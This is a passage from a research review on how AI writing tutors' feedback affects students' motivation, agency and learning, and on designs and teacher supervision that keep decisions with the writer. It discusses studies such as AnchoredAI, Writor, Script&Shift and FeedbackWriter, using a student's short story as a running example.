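*The emotional and motivational costs of poorly delivered academic feedback* (2025) separates the effects of tone and clarity, but uses imagined feedback from a human. 148 undergraduates read a short description of an email from a professor about their assignment and said how they would react. The email was either respectful or disrespectful, and either clear or a "hassle", meaning a long block of disorganised text with unclear requests.

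Students were less willing to take part in class after a disrespectful email, averaging 2.67 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 3.35 after a respectful one. Disorganisation lowered the average from 3.59 to 3.09 when the email was respectful, but made no clear difference when it was disrespectful, perhaps because students were already less willing to take part.

The second result is more relevant to AI tutors, because they are usually polite. A friendly tutor could lose much of the goodwill its tone creates if it buries its main point in a page of suggestions. When a student asks for everything that could be improved, a chatbot might produce something fairly close to the respectful but disorganised email.

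Tone made no clear difference to whether students would resubmit an assignment worth a lot of points, but they were less willing to resubmit one worth very few after a disrespectful email. The paper's figures for this question don't fit its five-point scale, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. Practice drafts usually carry few points or none, so harshness may do the most harm in the kind of writing students use AI tutors for.

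Most students said, in their own words, that they would work harder after a professor's critical email, whether or not it was respectful. But after a disrespectful email, some wanted to avoid more criticism or prove the professor wrong. One would try to learn what the professor required "rather than what is necessarily right". That student would revise, and might even get a better grade, but would let the professor decide what the essay should say.

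The study has two large weaknesses. The students predicted their reactions without seeing any comments on their own work, and people don't always predict their reactions well. The disrespectful email also contained no constructive feedback and didn't mention the student's progress, so the study can't separate the effect of a hostile tone from the effect of criticism that doesn't explain how to improve.

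### Reactions to ordinary AI feedback

Students who simply paste in a draft seem more likely to feel encouraged than discouraged. Chan, Lo and Wong (2024), in *Enhancing university level English proficiency with generative AI*, report a trial with 918 first-year students in Hong Kong who spoke English as a second language. The students had 30 minutes to write an essay on whether to ban tablets and smartphones for children under five. Later, 342 of them received up to 500 words of feedback from GPT-3.5, while the other 576 were only asked to revise. Both groups had five minutes to prepare and 20 minutes to revise.

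| | AI feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in essay score | 7.6 | 4.5 |
| Motivation to revise (out of 10) | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Engagement (out of 10) | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Positive emotions (out of 10) | 4.6 | 3.8 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in emotions. But the published figures match a comparison of 97 students in each group rather than the full groups of 342 and 576, and the paper doesn't explain why. If the same averages came from all 918 students, the difference in emotions would be significant too. That result would agree with the German experiment by Meyer and colleagues, in which AI feedback raised both motivation and positive emotions.

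The comparison group understandably had low motivation, since nobody had told them what was wrong with their essays. One student who got the feedback had not looked forward to rereading the essay, but said the comments gave the work "kind of a point". Almost any relevant comments might have had that effect.

Lo, Wong and Chan partly address this problem in *The impact of generative AI on essay revisions and student engagement*. Their trial of 1,102 students used the same essay question and may include some of the same people. The comparison group got general guidance a teacher had written in advance, and the group with AI feedback still reported more motivation and improved more. But nobody received a teacher's comments on their own essay, so the trial doesn't show that a chatbot motivates students better than a teacher would.

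Chan and colleagues also found that motivation and improvement were closely linked, and they suggest that feedback improved the essays partly by motivating students. But the students filled in the motivation questionnaire after revising, so a productive 20 minutes of revision might have led them to remember feeling more motivated.

Xiangming and Wei (2026), in *Interplay effects of AI feedback and individual differences on learners’ emotional responses*, collected 66 engineering students' emotional reactions to 396 pieces of chatbot feedback on their scientific reports. They compared three types of feedback on two types of report.

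The type of feedback, the type of report, and students' writing ability and skill at using feedback all helped predict positive emotions. None predicted negative emotions overall, although separate tests found some differences in particular feelings, including boredom. Some students may still have felt bad, but the researchers could not identify which ones would. As in Hong Kong, the feedback was not designed to be harsh.

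### Does criticism from a machine sting less?

Harsh criticism could plausibly hurt less from a chatbot than from a teacher. Leon doesn't have to face the chatbot in class, it can't think less of him, and nobody else needs to see its comments on his paragraph. A student who suspects her teacher of bias might also trust a program more, though models' feedback can be biased too.

A little evidence suggests that students' emotional reactions to feedback depend on its source. *Exploring Affective Engagement with Automated and Peer Feedback in L2 Writing* used Chinese undergraduates' drafts, journals and interviews, and found that automated feedback brought a mixture of trust and mild anxiety, while classmates' comments brought more varied emotions. But the classmates and the software presumably made different comments, so the source may not have caused the difference.

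The experiment by Yang and colleagues shows that harsh AI-written reviews can hurt. However, the researchers did not tell the writers who had produced the reviews, and only a minority guessed that it was ChatGPT. The writer who felt attacked thought a person had written the review, so the experiment does not show how he or she would have reacted knowing it came from a chatbot.

Less hurtful criticism may also be less encouraging. Chan and colleagues interviewed 16 of the students who had received AI feedback, and only one compared it favourably with feedback from a person. One student said it left them "somewhat disengaged and uninspired" because it felt impersonal. Another believed it had improved their essay but disliked taking instruction from an AI. *Emotionally Enriched Feedback via Generative AI* (2024) points out that online feedback of any kind lacks cues such as facial expressions,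 so a neutral comment may seem colder than it would from a teacher sitting beside the student.

To test whether criticism does less harm to students' writing when it comes from a machine, researchers should give students identical comments and tell half of the students that a teacher wrote them and the other half that an AI did. The published dataset *Feedback -Elmadag-Ghimire2026* comes from a similar experiment, which varied whether the feedback was positive or negative and whether it supposedly came from an instructor or an AI. Its main outcome is whether students intended to engage with the instructor, so researchers would also need to track who revises the draft and who starts another.

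### Beginners, second-language writers and fiction

Kluger and DeNisi found that feedback helped more when a task was simple or familiar, so that "people who probably need feedback the most benefit the least". A beginner has little attention to spare for worrying about being a bad writer. Their analysis covered many kinds of task and predates chatbots, so it is only indirect evidence about essays. But together with research on writers who doubt their ability, it suggests that harsh feedback will harm the weakest students most. Those students may also get more of it, since models used more disapproving language when told that a student was a low achiever.

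The evidence on ordinary AI feedback is fairly reassuring for second-language writers, because students in Hong Kong and Germany felt more motivated with it than without it. Their particular risk is probably being discouraged by the number of comments. A tutor can find an error in nearly every line of a learner's draft, and 30 corrections could be discouraging even if they are all correct and courteous. None of these experiments varied the number of comments, so there is no good estimate of how many are too many.

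Fiction writers may take criticism more personally than essay writers, especially if a story draws on their own lives. A comment like "The ending doesn't work" may also be harder to act on in a story, which has no thesis for the ending to match. Both points are guesses, because Rashkin and colleagues' experiment on stories did not involve the writers.

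## Designs that leave decisions to the writer

Even polite, accurate feedback can lead a student to write something she didn't intend. Several research groups have built tools meant to leave decisions to the writer, and have tested them mostly by asking people how much control they felt.

### Feeling in control, being in control and learning

Researchers usually use questionnaires to measure agency, or the writer's control, and ownership, or her sense that the finished text is her own. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, averaged four ratings from 1 to 7: how much ownership people felt over the content, how responsible they felt for the text, and how personally and how emotionally connected they felt to it. Siddiqui, Feliciano and colleagues (2025), in *AI in the Writing Process*, asked students how much they agreed with statements such as "I felt in control during the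 writing process".

Students can feel more in control of their writing without having more control. Siddiqui and colleagues compared students who wrote the same essay with an AI tool called Script&Shift, with a chatbot, or in a plain editor with no AI. Students with the plain editor made every decision themselves, but they rated their control at 5.8 out of 7, lower than the 6.6 from students with Script&Shift. Nobody can have more control over an essay than someone writing it alone, so the ratings must partly reflect something else, perhaps how well the work was going. Students with the chatbot rated their control at only 3.3 but mostly agreed (6.1) that the AI had not replaced their writing, two answers that are also hard to reconcile.

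Records of what people did are a better guide to actual control. They can show who asked for help, how much suggested text went into the draft and how much of the draft changed. But a student who types every word herself may still be following a tutor's instructions line by line. A stricter test, which none of the experiments in this section used, would be to ask writers beforehand what they want to say and then check whether the finished text says it.

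How much control writers have does not by itself determine how much they learn. A student using a plain editor makes every decision but may repeat the same mistake for years. The adults who practised cover letters did learn, even though their tool did nearly all the rewriting. None of the studies below tested whether people wrote better afterwards without AI.

### When the mistake is deliberate

Agency matters most when a writer breaks a rule on purpose. Suppose Leon's next assignment is a short story, and he begins:

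> I wasn't scared of the dog. I want to explain that first. I crossed the road because it was sunnier on the other side, I think, or maybe because of the rain. My sister Maya says I ran. I only ran to keep up with her. Then Mia laughed, but not at me.

The boy telling the story is terrified of the dog and won't admit it, even to himself, which makes him what literary scholars call an unreliable narrator. "Mia", though, is just a slip, because Leon meant to write "Maya".

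*Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (Brei, Henry and colleagues, 2025) lists signs of an unreliable narrator, including a defensive tone, hedges such as "I think" and "maybe", contradictions, and another character who tells the events differently. Leon's opening has all four. Most of these would be faults in an essay, so a tutor that treated his story as an essay might ask him to decide what the weather was, cut the hedges and say why the boy crossed the road. Following that advice would give him "I crossed the road because I was scared of the dog," which is clearer but ruins the story.

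Such narrators have been hard for language models to recognise. Brei and colleagues hired ten people with literature training to label 817 short first-person texts, tested six language models on the same task, and called the task very challenging. Those models are now old, and a current chatbot might well recognise what Leon is doing, but it would still have to distinguish his planned contradictions from his accidental mistake with the name.

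AI tutors' advice may lean towards the conventional. Stahl and colleagues trained a model on human ratings of story feedback, and they warn that following the shared taste of particular raters could suppress unconventional style. In *StoryScope* (2026), a comparison of human and AI fiction, narrators explained the theme outright in 77% of the AI stories and 52% of the human ones. A model that writes this way may also advise Leon to explain the theme, though the comparison did not cover advice. In *TombWriter* (2026), a study of writing stories with AI, one writer complained that the AI stereotyped the characters, whereas the writer would "play with those stereotypes but also subvert them".

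The designs below don't seem to have been tried on fiction, so the effects described for Leon's story are predictions based on how the designs work.

### Help only on request

The editor that Zhang and colleagues built shows a suggested sentence only when the writer clicks a button. The sentence appears in light grey at the cursor, and she can accept it with a keystroke or keep typing.

The researchers tested it on 176 adults with university degrees. Each wrote three pieces of at least 200 words: a business email without AI, a project proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", which the editor presented as a style and tone coach.

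| | Email, no AI | Proposal, AI suggestions | Cover letter, "Emma" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership (1–7) | 5.6 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Satisfaction with the text (1–7) | 4.8 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Share of the text from AI | 0% | 31% | 28% |

People felt less ownership of the texts they wrote with AI, even when the AI was called a coach, but they were more satisfied with those texts. They also found the work easier, by about 0.9 points on a 7-point scale. Raters thought the proposals were slightly worse than the emails and saw no clear difference for the cover letters.

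Half of the participants had supplied a sample of their own writing for the model to imitate. Their sense of ownership of the cover letter averaged 5.2, compared with 4.3 for the others. But participants whose suggestions matched their style also accepted more of them, which raised the AI's share of the text by about five percentage points. That may suit someone applying for a job, but it seems bad for a student, who could find it harder to notice which sentences she didn't think of herself.

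The experiment offers limited evidence about help on request because it had no group with unrequested suggestions for comparison. Each kind of help also went with a different kind of text, so part of the drop in ownership may come from the task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Still, the results show that people can lose a sense of ownership even when they ask for every suggestion.

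If Leon got stuck after his last line and clicked the button, he might see "My heart pounded as I remembered the dog's teeth." This gives away what the boy is hiding, though Leon could ignore it. Because this editor only continues the text, it would never give him unwanted comments about the weather, but it would never alert him to "Mia" either.

### Comments tied to a passage

*AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) puts AI feedback in the margin of a Word document and attaches each comment to the words it concerns. The student asks a question about the whole text, gets a set of short comments, and decides what to do about each. In a chat window, she would get one long answer and have to match it to her draft herself.

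Twenty-two university students tried both formats. In each, they revised two average-scoring sample essays for an American college admissions test, spending up to eight minutes on the language of one and up to eight on the organisation of the other.

| | Chat | Margin comments |
|---|---|---|
| Words per paste, revising language | 199 | 35 |
| Words per paste, revising organisation | 186 | 69 |
| Share of essay changed, revising language | 22.5% | 6.8% |
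| Agreement with "I am the main contributor" | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Agreement with having felt in control | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Mental demand (0–100) | 52 | 81 |

With chat, revisions also altered sentences that had nothing wrong with them. One student said, "I kind of just copy-pasted the whole revised essay." With margin comments, students pasted much less at a time and felt more responsible for the result. When students were working on organisation, the share of the essay that changed did not clearly differ between chat and margin comments, probably because reorganising requires larger changes anyway.

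People's behavior here matched how they felt, which is better evidence of agency than a questionnaire alone. The comments also took much more effort, which several students liked. One said the comments made them think about which changes they wanted. But the experiment with deliberately flawed suggestions showed that making separate decisions doesn't guarantee thought.

The students were revising strangers' essays, so they had little reason to defend the content. Lou and colleagues also conclude that the revisions were of comparable quality, but they give no scores to support this.

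Margin comments show the student where to look, so she no longer decides that herself. Lou and colleagues criticise Canvas, ChatGPT's editing window, because the writer has to select the passage that needs work. The complaint is fair for someone with a report due, but selecting the passage gives a student some practice at noticing problems.

Comments let Leon decide on each suggestion separately. He could dismiss a comment that sunshine and rain contradict each other, and accept another that "Mia" should perhaps be "Maya". If a chatbot sent back a corrected version of the whole story, he might be glad about the name and not notice that the weather had changed too. The number of comments could still wear him down, though. Students in the experiment got an average of 14.5 per task, and if a dozen of Leon's were objections to things he had done on purpose, he might begin to doubt his narrator.

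### Questions and reader reactions

Writor leaves even the wording of each change to the student. To design it, *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* draws on interviews with ten tutors from university writing centres, which changed decades ago from correcting students' papers to helping students revise them. Eight of the tutors said they react as readers instead of giving instructions. One never gives a student more than four words in a row, because students tend to take a tutor's sentence and use it.

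Writor's criticisms follow the same approach. Each ends with a question, and some describe how a reader might react to a passage. The student first sees at most five criticisms and three compliments. She can ask about any of them, but the tool is not supposed to give her wording she could paste into her draft.

Thirty writing teachers, tutors and AI researchers reviewed the tool. Of the 25 who answered a question about copyable text, 21 said they never got any. In the chat records of the other four, 5 of 94 exchanges contained copyable text. The restriction mostly worked, but a persistent student might get around it.

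The reviewers rated the feedback's overall helpfulness at 3.0 out of 5 and gave specificity their lowest score. Some found the comments too general. Others found them too specific, and one said of the changes the tool had highlighted, "I would feel pressured to do that." They thought Writor was better than ordinary chatbots but worse than teachers and writing-centre tutors, though they based this on experience rather than a side-by-side test. No students took part, so we don't know whether a tired student would answer the questions or go to a chatbot that rewrites the paragraph.

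A tool that never writes for students can still steer them. The researchers acknowledge that the model shapes the revision through what it criticises, praises and ignores. For example, Leon could easily take the question "Why did he really cross the road?" as an instruction to tell the reader why.

A reader's reaction would probably help Leon more. If Writor replied, "As a reader, I'm not sure I believe him about the dog," that would be a criticism of an essay but a good sign for this story. Leon knows what he intended, so he can tell which it is without the tool having to guess. This method is less useful for the wrong name, since "As a reader, I wondered who Mia was" is a roundabout way to point it out.

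### Stating goals first

Another way to avoid guessing is to ask the writer what she wants. *From Intention to Text* (Fan, Davis and Viberg, 2026) presents WriteFlow, a writing assistant designed to do this. The writer talks through her plans aloud, and the assistant turns them into a list of goals. She decides what counts as success by accepting or rejecting each goal and changing them as the draft develops. She can later get an evaluation of whether the text meets her goals.

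Twelve people aged 23 to 29, all with expertise in how people use computers, tried a prototype assistant for about two hours. They believed it was automatic, but a researcher was operating it with replies from GPT-4o. The participants planned a critique of TikTok, then looked for mismatches between a prepared paragraph and a revised outline.

Several said that talking helped them clarify vague ideas. "I might say a lot of nonsense at first," one explained, but she became clearer as she went on. Another liked comparing options and then accepting or rejecting them at each decision. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers did not evaluate anyone's writing. It therefore shows that some experienced writers like working this way, but provides little evidence about whether their texts came closer to what they intended.

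Younger writers may find setting goals harder. Writor also begins with goals, and three of its reviewers warned that students might not know how to set them. Goals can be difficult even for adults. When Fan, Davis and Viberg surveyed 17 students before designing WriteFlow, the students reported that the most stressful parts of academic writing were setting goals and dealing with changes to them. Suggesting a goal can also take a decision away from the writer. If the assistant proposed "Make the narrator's feelings clear" and Leon accepted because it sounded sensible, he would have given up the story he wanted to write before drafting it.

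This design would handle Leon's story best if he had a goal of his own. He could write, "The narrator is scared but won't admit it, and readers should work that out." The contradictory weather would serve that goal and "Mia" wouldn't, so a capable model would have reason to leave the weather alone and flag "Mia". It could also single out "but not at me" as his best touch. Leon could do this without special software by typing the same sentence above his story in any chatbot. But he would already have to know what he is trying to do, and many writers find that out by drafting.

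### Separate help for separate tasks

Script&Shift, the tool that Siddiqui and colleagues tested, divides AI help among several assistants. One helps with brainstorming, another with detail, and others give feedback or comment on the audience. The student has to decide what kind of help she needs, whereas in a chatbot a request for feedback can easily turn into a request for a new paragraph. She also arranges her text in layers that she can move around.

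The researchers randomly assigned 90 undergraduates to three groups of 30 and had each student use a set of sources to write an essay of 800 to 1,000 words about advertising. The chatbot and Script&Shift both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| | Script&Shift | Chatbot | Plain editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt in control (1–7) | 6.6 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Content with the writing (1–7) | 6.3 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Comfortable publishing it under own name (1–7) | 5.9 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
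| Average essay score | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The differences between groups in the first three rows are large, but essay scores varied so much within each group that these differences could easily be due to chance.

Two raters also looked for signs that students had worked with the ideas in the sources instead of repeating them. Essays written with Script&Shift contained more analysis (inferences that went beyond a source) than those of either other group, and more evaluation of the sources than the chatbot group's essays. The groups did not differ clearly in how often they combined sources, elaborated on them or applied them to the real world. The extra analysis is encouraging, but some of it may have come from the AI, since the raters judged only the finished essays.

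The chatbot group's ratings are surprisingly low. Zhang and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with texts they had written with AI than with texts they had written alone, but the students who used this chatbot were far less satisfied than those who had no AI. Almost any alternative would compare well with a chatbot that people disliked. Script&Shift differs from the chatbot in both its layout and its separate assistants, so the experiment can't show that separating the tasks made the difference. Some of the researchers who ran the experiment had also designed Script&Shift, so a test by another group would be useful.

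The two feedback assistants in Script&Shift don't let writers type their own instructions, so Leon couldn't tell them that his narrator is unreliable, and they might flag every hedge. He would do better with an assistant that accepts instructions, or with a version of the tool that let him state his goal once for all its assistants.

### A week in a writing course

Most of these experiments lasted two hours or less and used tasks that the participants had no need to do themselves. *Lessons from Real-World Deployment of a Cognition-Preserving Writing Tool* reports on 49 first-year students at an American university who used VISAR for a week on essays for their writing course. The students had already written a first draft on a topic of their choice.

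VISAR shows an argument as a map of linked boxes containing claims, evidence and counterarguments, and editing the map also changes the text. Students can ask for "sparks", which suggest evidence or counterarguments or point out weak logic. They can also ask for ideas to elaborate on or have the AI generate a new draft. The draft is deliberately rough so that students will revise it.

| Feature | Share of recorded actions |
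|---|---|
| Working on the map | 71% |
| Sparks | 13% |
| Ideas to elaborate | 10% |
| Generating a new draft | 6% |

The researchers conclude that students naturally choose features that preserve their own thinking when a tool offers them. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because most of the actions on the map were edits to the text in a box. A student might make dozens of those edits in an hour, while a single click on the draft button could replace the whole essay. Students generated 95 drafts in 66 writing sessions, or about 1.4 per session.

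An experienced English teacher scored the 37 essays that were complete enough to judge. Students who used more sparks had clearer claims and better evidence. Those who worked more on the map had stronger reasoning and dealt better with opposing views. Those who generated more drafts had weaker claims, evidence and reasoning. Generating drafts may have replaced thinking, but because students chose which features to use, those with weak arguments may simply have asked for more drafts. The essays were also written with AI help, so the scores don't show what the students could do alone.

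The only test of learning was a quiz about argumentative writing, which 14 students took before and after using VISAR. Their average rose from 5.8 to 7.5 out of 8. But the questions were the same both times, there was no comparison class, and the students were taking a course that teaches the same material. A high quiz score also doesn't show that students will support their claims with evidence when they write. The researchers say they have no data on whether the gains lasted or carried over to later assignments.

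The week does show that students will use such features for a real assignment. Interviews with four of them suggest that some were fairly critical. They rejected wording that didn't sound like them, and several checked references after finding that the AI had made some up.

### Should a tutor ever supply text?

The rule "never supply text" is attractive because it is easy to state and check. It also makes copying harder, and the results from AnchoredAI and VISAR both give some reason to worry about large blocks of ready-made text.

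The rule is less effective at protecting agency. A tutor that only asks questions can still persuade Leon to drop his narrator. Script&Shift could generate text, yet its users reported more control than any other group in that experiment. They also seem to have benefited from active use. Those who used the AI features more showed more signs of working with the ideas (a correlation of 0.61), although more engaged students may simply do more of both.

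The rule also conflicts with evidence that people learn from examples, such as the finding that adults wrote better cover letters after only looking at a revised one. Writing-centre tutors' methods inspired Writor's ban on copyable text, but eight of the ten tutors interviewed said they routinely teach by example. One explains how to structure an introduction by describing an imaginary paper about apples. Two of the writers who tried WriteFlow also said they would prefer a good worked example to a long written evaluation.

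Writor puts a "Find Example" button under each criticism. The button looks for a place where the student has already done what the criticism asks for. If there isn't one, the tool gives an analogy or an example on a different topic. Either way, the student sees what good writing looks like without getting new text to paste in.

Nobody has tested whether students learn as much from such examples. The adults saw improved versions of their own letters, which made the differences easy to spot, but a student might not see how a paragraph about apples relates to hers. A tutor could instead show her an improved version of her own paragraph, then hide it while she rewrites, much as Benjamin Franklin rebuilt essays from his notes. She could still compare the two versions but couldn't copy. However, she would remember someone else's solution, which matters more for a story than for a cover letter.

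For Leon's story, an example from a different story is safer. A tutor could show him two sentences by another unreliable narrator: "I let my brother win at chess. I let him win every time." Leon can see how the second sentence reveals, without any explanation, that the boy isn't really letting his brother win. Since Leon's own story has no chess in it, he still has to work out how to do the same with a dog.

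## How teachers can limit and supervise the tutor

Leon's teacher can decide when her class may use a chatbot, how much help students may ask it for, and whether anyone checks its comments before students see them. She can also ask classmates to comment. These arrangements guard against different risks, and most of them take time.

### A first draft without AI

The simplest rule is that students finish a first draft before they open the tutor. This mainly protects them against dependence, because they have to work out what to say themselves. It also helps them keep control of their writing, because a student who has already argued in his own words that school should start at 9 can tell when a suggestion changes his argument.

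The largest study of anything like this rule covered statistics, data analysis and similar subjects rather than writing. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) helped instructors design AI tools for their own classes. Most of the instructors made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before the AI gave an answer. The researchers randomly chose which classes got the tools immediately and which waited a term, with 7,200 students in total. Compared with earlier years, scores in exams without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations more in the classes with the tools (plausible range 0.06 to 0.59).

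That requirement may have helped, but instructors also used AI for exam practice, role-play and questions about the course, and the trial was too small to show which uses worked. The tool can hold back the answer to a statistics problem until the student has tried it, but an essay has no such answer, so a teacher would have to decide what counts as an attempt.

Most experiments on essay feedback begin with a finished draft, so they can't show whether drafting first matters. Drafting first doesn't guarantee learning, since the German students who received AI feedback on a finished draft wrote their next essay no better than the others. To test a draft-first rule, researchers could give all students the same tutor, require a randomly chosen half to finish a draft before using it, and later have both halves write about a new topic without the tutor.

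The rule is also hard to enforce at home. Almost half of the students in the experiment with flawed suggestions told Tao and colleagues that they had already used AI on their first drafts. Leon's teacher could have the class draft by hand in a lesson, but this would take time from other teaching. Some students will also get stuck before they have a draft. A classmate who asks "What annoys you most about the school day?" could get them started without giving them any text.

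### A limit on prompts

A teacher who doesn't want to ban AI during drafting could ration it. Christenson, de Langis and colleagues tried this in a pilot study at the University of Minnesota, *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026). They gave 24 students about half an hour to write at least 300 words on whether students should choose courses that interest them over courses likely to lead to jobs. Eight students had no AI, and eight could use a chatbot freely. The other eight could send it only three prompts and got replies of at most 100 words. The researchers had told the model to keep these replies general.

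| | No AI | Limited AI | Unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would submit the essay as their own work | – | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Similarity of essay to the AI's replies (0–1) | – | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Average number of prompts | – | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Average writing time, in minutes | 22.5 | 27.8 | 30.4 |
| Average grade | 88.7% | 88.4% | 89.4% |

Christenson and colleagues suggest that limiting AI may preserve students' sense of authorship while keeping the benefits of help. But only three more students with limited access than with unlimited access said they felt ownership of their work. If the limit had no effect, and seven of these 16 students would have said yes in either group, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance almost a third of the time. The other six students with unlimited access said they were unsure, rather than saying no.

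The difference in similarity was not statistically significant either. Even in a larger study, it would be hard to interpret, because a short, general reply contains less for an essay to resemble, however the student uses the reply.

Most students in the limited group thought their ability to organise ideas had improved. But two writing consultants gave that group's essays an average of 4.3 out of 5 for organisation, the same as essays written without AI and lower than the unlimited group's 4.7. With so few essays, the order of these averages could easily have been different.

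A limit might teach students to save their questions for important problems, but the evidence for this is weak. The limited group used 35% of its prompts for "major revisions", while the unlimited group used 36% for minor ones. But the limited group sent only about 20 prompts in total, so its 35% amounts to about seven prompts. The researchers also counted asking the chatbot to rewrite the whole essay as a major revision, which teachers are unlikely to want.

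Six of the eight students in each AI group started writing before they asked for help, so a rule requiring a draft first would have changed little for them. These students may not be typical, since most participants considered themselves strong writers and nobody needed the essay for a grade. The pilot did not test anyone's unaided writing afterwards, so it provides no evidence on dependence.

### Comments that staff approve first

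Limiting use doesn't stop the tutor from giving bad advice, which a teacher can catch only by reading the comments. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes FeedbackWriter, a tool that shows AI comments to a teaching assistant instead of the student. The researchers tested it in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan with 354 students and 11 assistants.

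The course's rubric had about 35 items per essay. For each item, GPT-4o highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the essay met the requirement, and drafted a comment. If something was missing, the comment asked a question, such as "Who is bearing the burden of the tax?", without giving the answer. The assistant could accept, edit or discard the comment, or use one that instructors had written in earlier years. The final comment box started empty, so nothing reached a student unless the assistant put it there.

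Students wrote two essays, each with a draft and a revision. On the first essay, some assistants had the AI suggestions and the others had only the rubric and the earlier comments. The two groups switched for the second essay.

#### Better revisions, but no more learning

Essays improved by an average of 23 percentage points between drafts when assistants had AI suggestions, and by 17 points when they did not. After adjusting for the quality of the first draft and other differences, Lu and colleagues estimated the effect at d = 0.50. But the two groups did about equally well in a quiz on the same economics the day after the revision was due. Both the quiz and the essay rubric assessed economics rather than prose, so the trial doesn't show whether anyone became a better writer.

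The effect on revisions may be smaller than it looks, because GPT-4o also scored the essays, using the same method that had produced the suggestions. A student who fixed what the model had marked as missing would therefore get a higher score. Lu and colleagues compared the model's scores for 60 essays with an expert's ratings and found 85% agreement. This suggests the scores are generally reliable but doesn't rule out a small advantage for essays revised with the model's advice.

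Students whose assistants had AI suggestions also received far more feedback. Comments averaged 286 words per essay instead of 157, and on the second assignment students got 15 comments on a first draft instead of 7.5. The extra feedback could explain much of the improvement. Nobody asked the students whether they found it discouraging.

#### How often assistants overruled the AI

The assistants reversed 11.3% of the AI's judgments about whether an essay met a requirement and kept the rest. Of the comments they sent, 51% were AI suggestions and 22% were comments from earlier years. They edited 806 comments after inserting them.

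Students could not have made some of these edits themselves. One student had called two kinds of milk "substitutes", when the course required the more exact term "substitutes in consumption". The AI's question was so general that the student might have thought the essay already answered it, so the assistant added, "What kind of substitutes are they?" When a student had misunderstood a whole concept, assistants sometimes replaced several small comments with one about the concept. Leon's teacher could do the same by deleting the remarks about "way better" and the buses and keeping only the one about his conclusion.

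The assistants changed 0.7 judgments per first draft on the second assignment, down from 4.7 on the first. Lu and colleagues think the number fell because they had made the second rubric more explicit. Better instructions to the model can therefore save some of the work of correcting it, at least when a teacher can list what a good answer contains, which is easier for an economics assignment than for a short story.

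The trial compared assistants with and without AI suggestions, so it shows that AI can help staff give feedback. No group of students received the AI's comments unchecked, so the trial couldn't measure how much staff improve them. The best evidence for having staff check the comments is that assistants who knew the subject found so much to correct.

### An AI assistant for the teacher

Giving teachers AI doesn't always help their students. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, by Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, reports a trial in a chain of Turkish middle and high schools that randomly gave some teachers an AI assistant. Those teachers' students lost 0.11 SD in intrinsic motivation and found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Achievement did not change on average, but it fell among students of lower-performing teachers. Kirschner's *Efficient ≠ Good* puts that drop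 at 0.13 SD and the drop in those students' confidence at 0.18 SD.

The ten-week trial in spring 2025 covered 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* explains that teachers used the assistant mainly to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams, so the results don't show what happens when teachers use AI to comment on essays. Teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools, which probably made the difference between the groups smaller.

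The way teachers worked with the AI may explain why the results were worse in Turkey than in Michigan. According to Kirschner, the typical conversation in Turkey contained only two prompts from the teacher, which suggests that many teachers used the output with little change. In Michigan, the assistants had earned top grades in the course and spent a semester learning to give feedback, and they had to choose every comment themselves. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers treat AI output as a first draft while weaker ones use it unchanged. But the researchers did not observe lessons or analyse the materials, so this is a guess. The two trials also differed in the students' ages, the task and the outcomes.

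The trial by Li and colleagues gives this explanation some support. The instructors in the trial designed the tools for their own classes and kept adjusting them, and students learned more with no detectable change in engagement or satisfaction. This suggests that a "teacher approves" button will help little if Leon's teacher presses it without reading what she is approving.

### Teachers, classmates and AI compared

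A teacher who can't read every comment might give some drafts to the AI and some to classmates for feedback. *Teacher, peer, or AI?* (Weidlich, Gotsch and colleagues, 2025) compared feedback from all three sources in an education course at the University of Zurich. Ninety students wrote an assignment about evaluating a school, received feedback from a teacher, a classmate or GPT-4, and then revised their work. All the feedback followed the same template and arrived after a week, and students did not know its source.

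Students rated the AI feedback 8.5 out of 10 for fairness on average, and the teachers' feedback 6.7. But the teachers' feedback led to better arguments, with revised assignments scoring 3.0 out of 4 compared with 2.6 after AI feedback (d = 0.82). This means the average student with a teacher's comments argued better than about 79% of those with the AI's. That students preferred the less helpful feedback is a good reason not to choose a tutor by student satisfaction.

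Classmates' feedback improved formal aspects, such as referencing and typing errors, as much as the teachers' feedback did, and both improved them more than the AI's did. Students were also more willing to revise after a classmate's comments than after a teacher's or the AI's. The three kinds of feedback made no clear difference to the accuracy of the content.

Every student had reviewed someone else's draft, so the experiment compares only the benefit of receiving comments. In an ordinary class, students may also learn from reviewing each other's work, which would make classmates' feedback even more valuable. However, the AI was an older model, each group had only about 30 students, and nobody tested how well the students could write afterwards without help.

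#### Using both

*Writing With Machines and Peers* (Zhu, Wang and Searsmith, 2025) describes a course in which ten graduate students drafted a 3,500-word paper, revised it after feedback from an AI reviewer, and revised it again after feedback from classmates. They relied on the AI mostly for surface edits and for checking their work against the rubric, and on classmates for ideas and the conventions of their field.

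One student, whom the researchers call Ethan, rejected the AI's suggestion to add more theories and decided to wait for his classmates' views. When a classmate suggested one of the same theories, he wrote "Oh, good idea!" but still left it out. He did add a missing part of his framework when a classmate pointed it out.

This arrangement gives students a second opinion, which could protect them from both bad advice and overpraise. Overpraise was a problem here too, as some students took high AI scores to mean that a section needed no more work. One student who got top marks on everything except communication mostly corrected her grammar. A classmate who is confused by a section can show the writer that it isn't finished.

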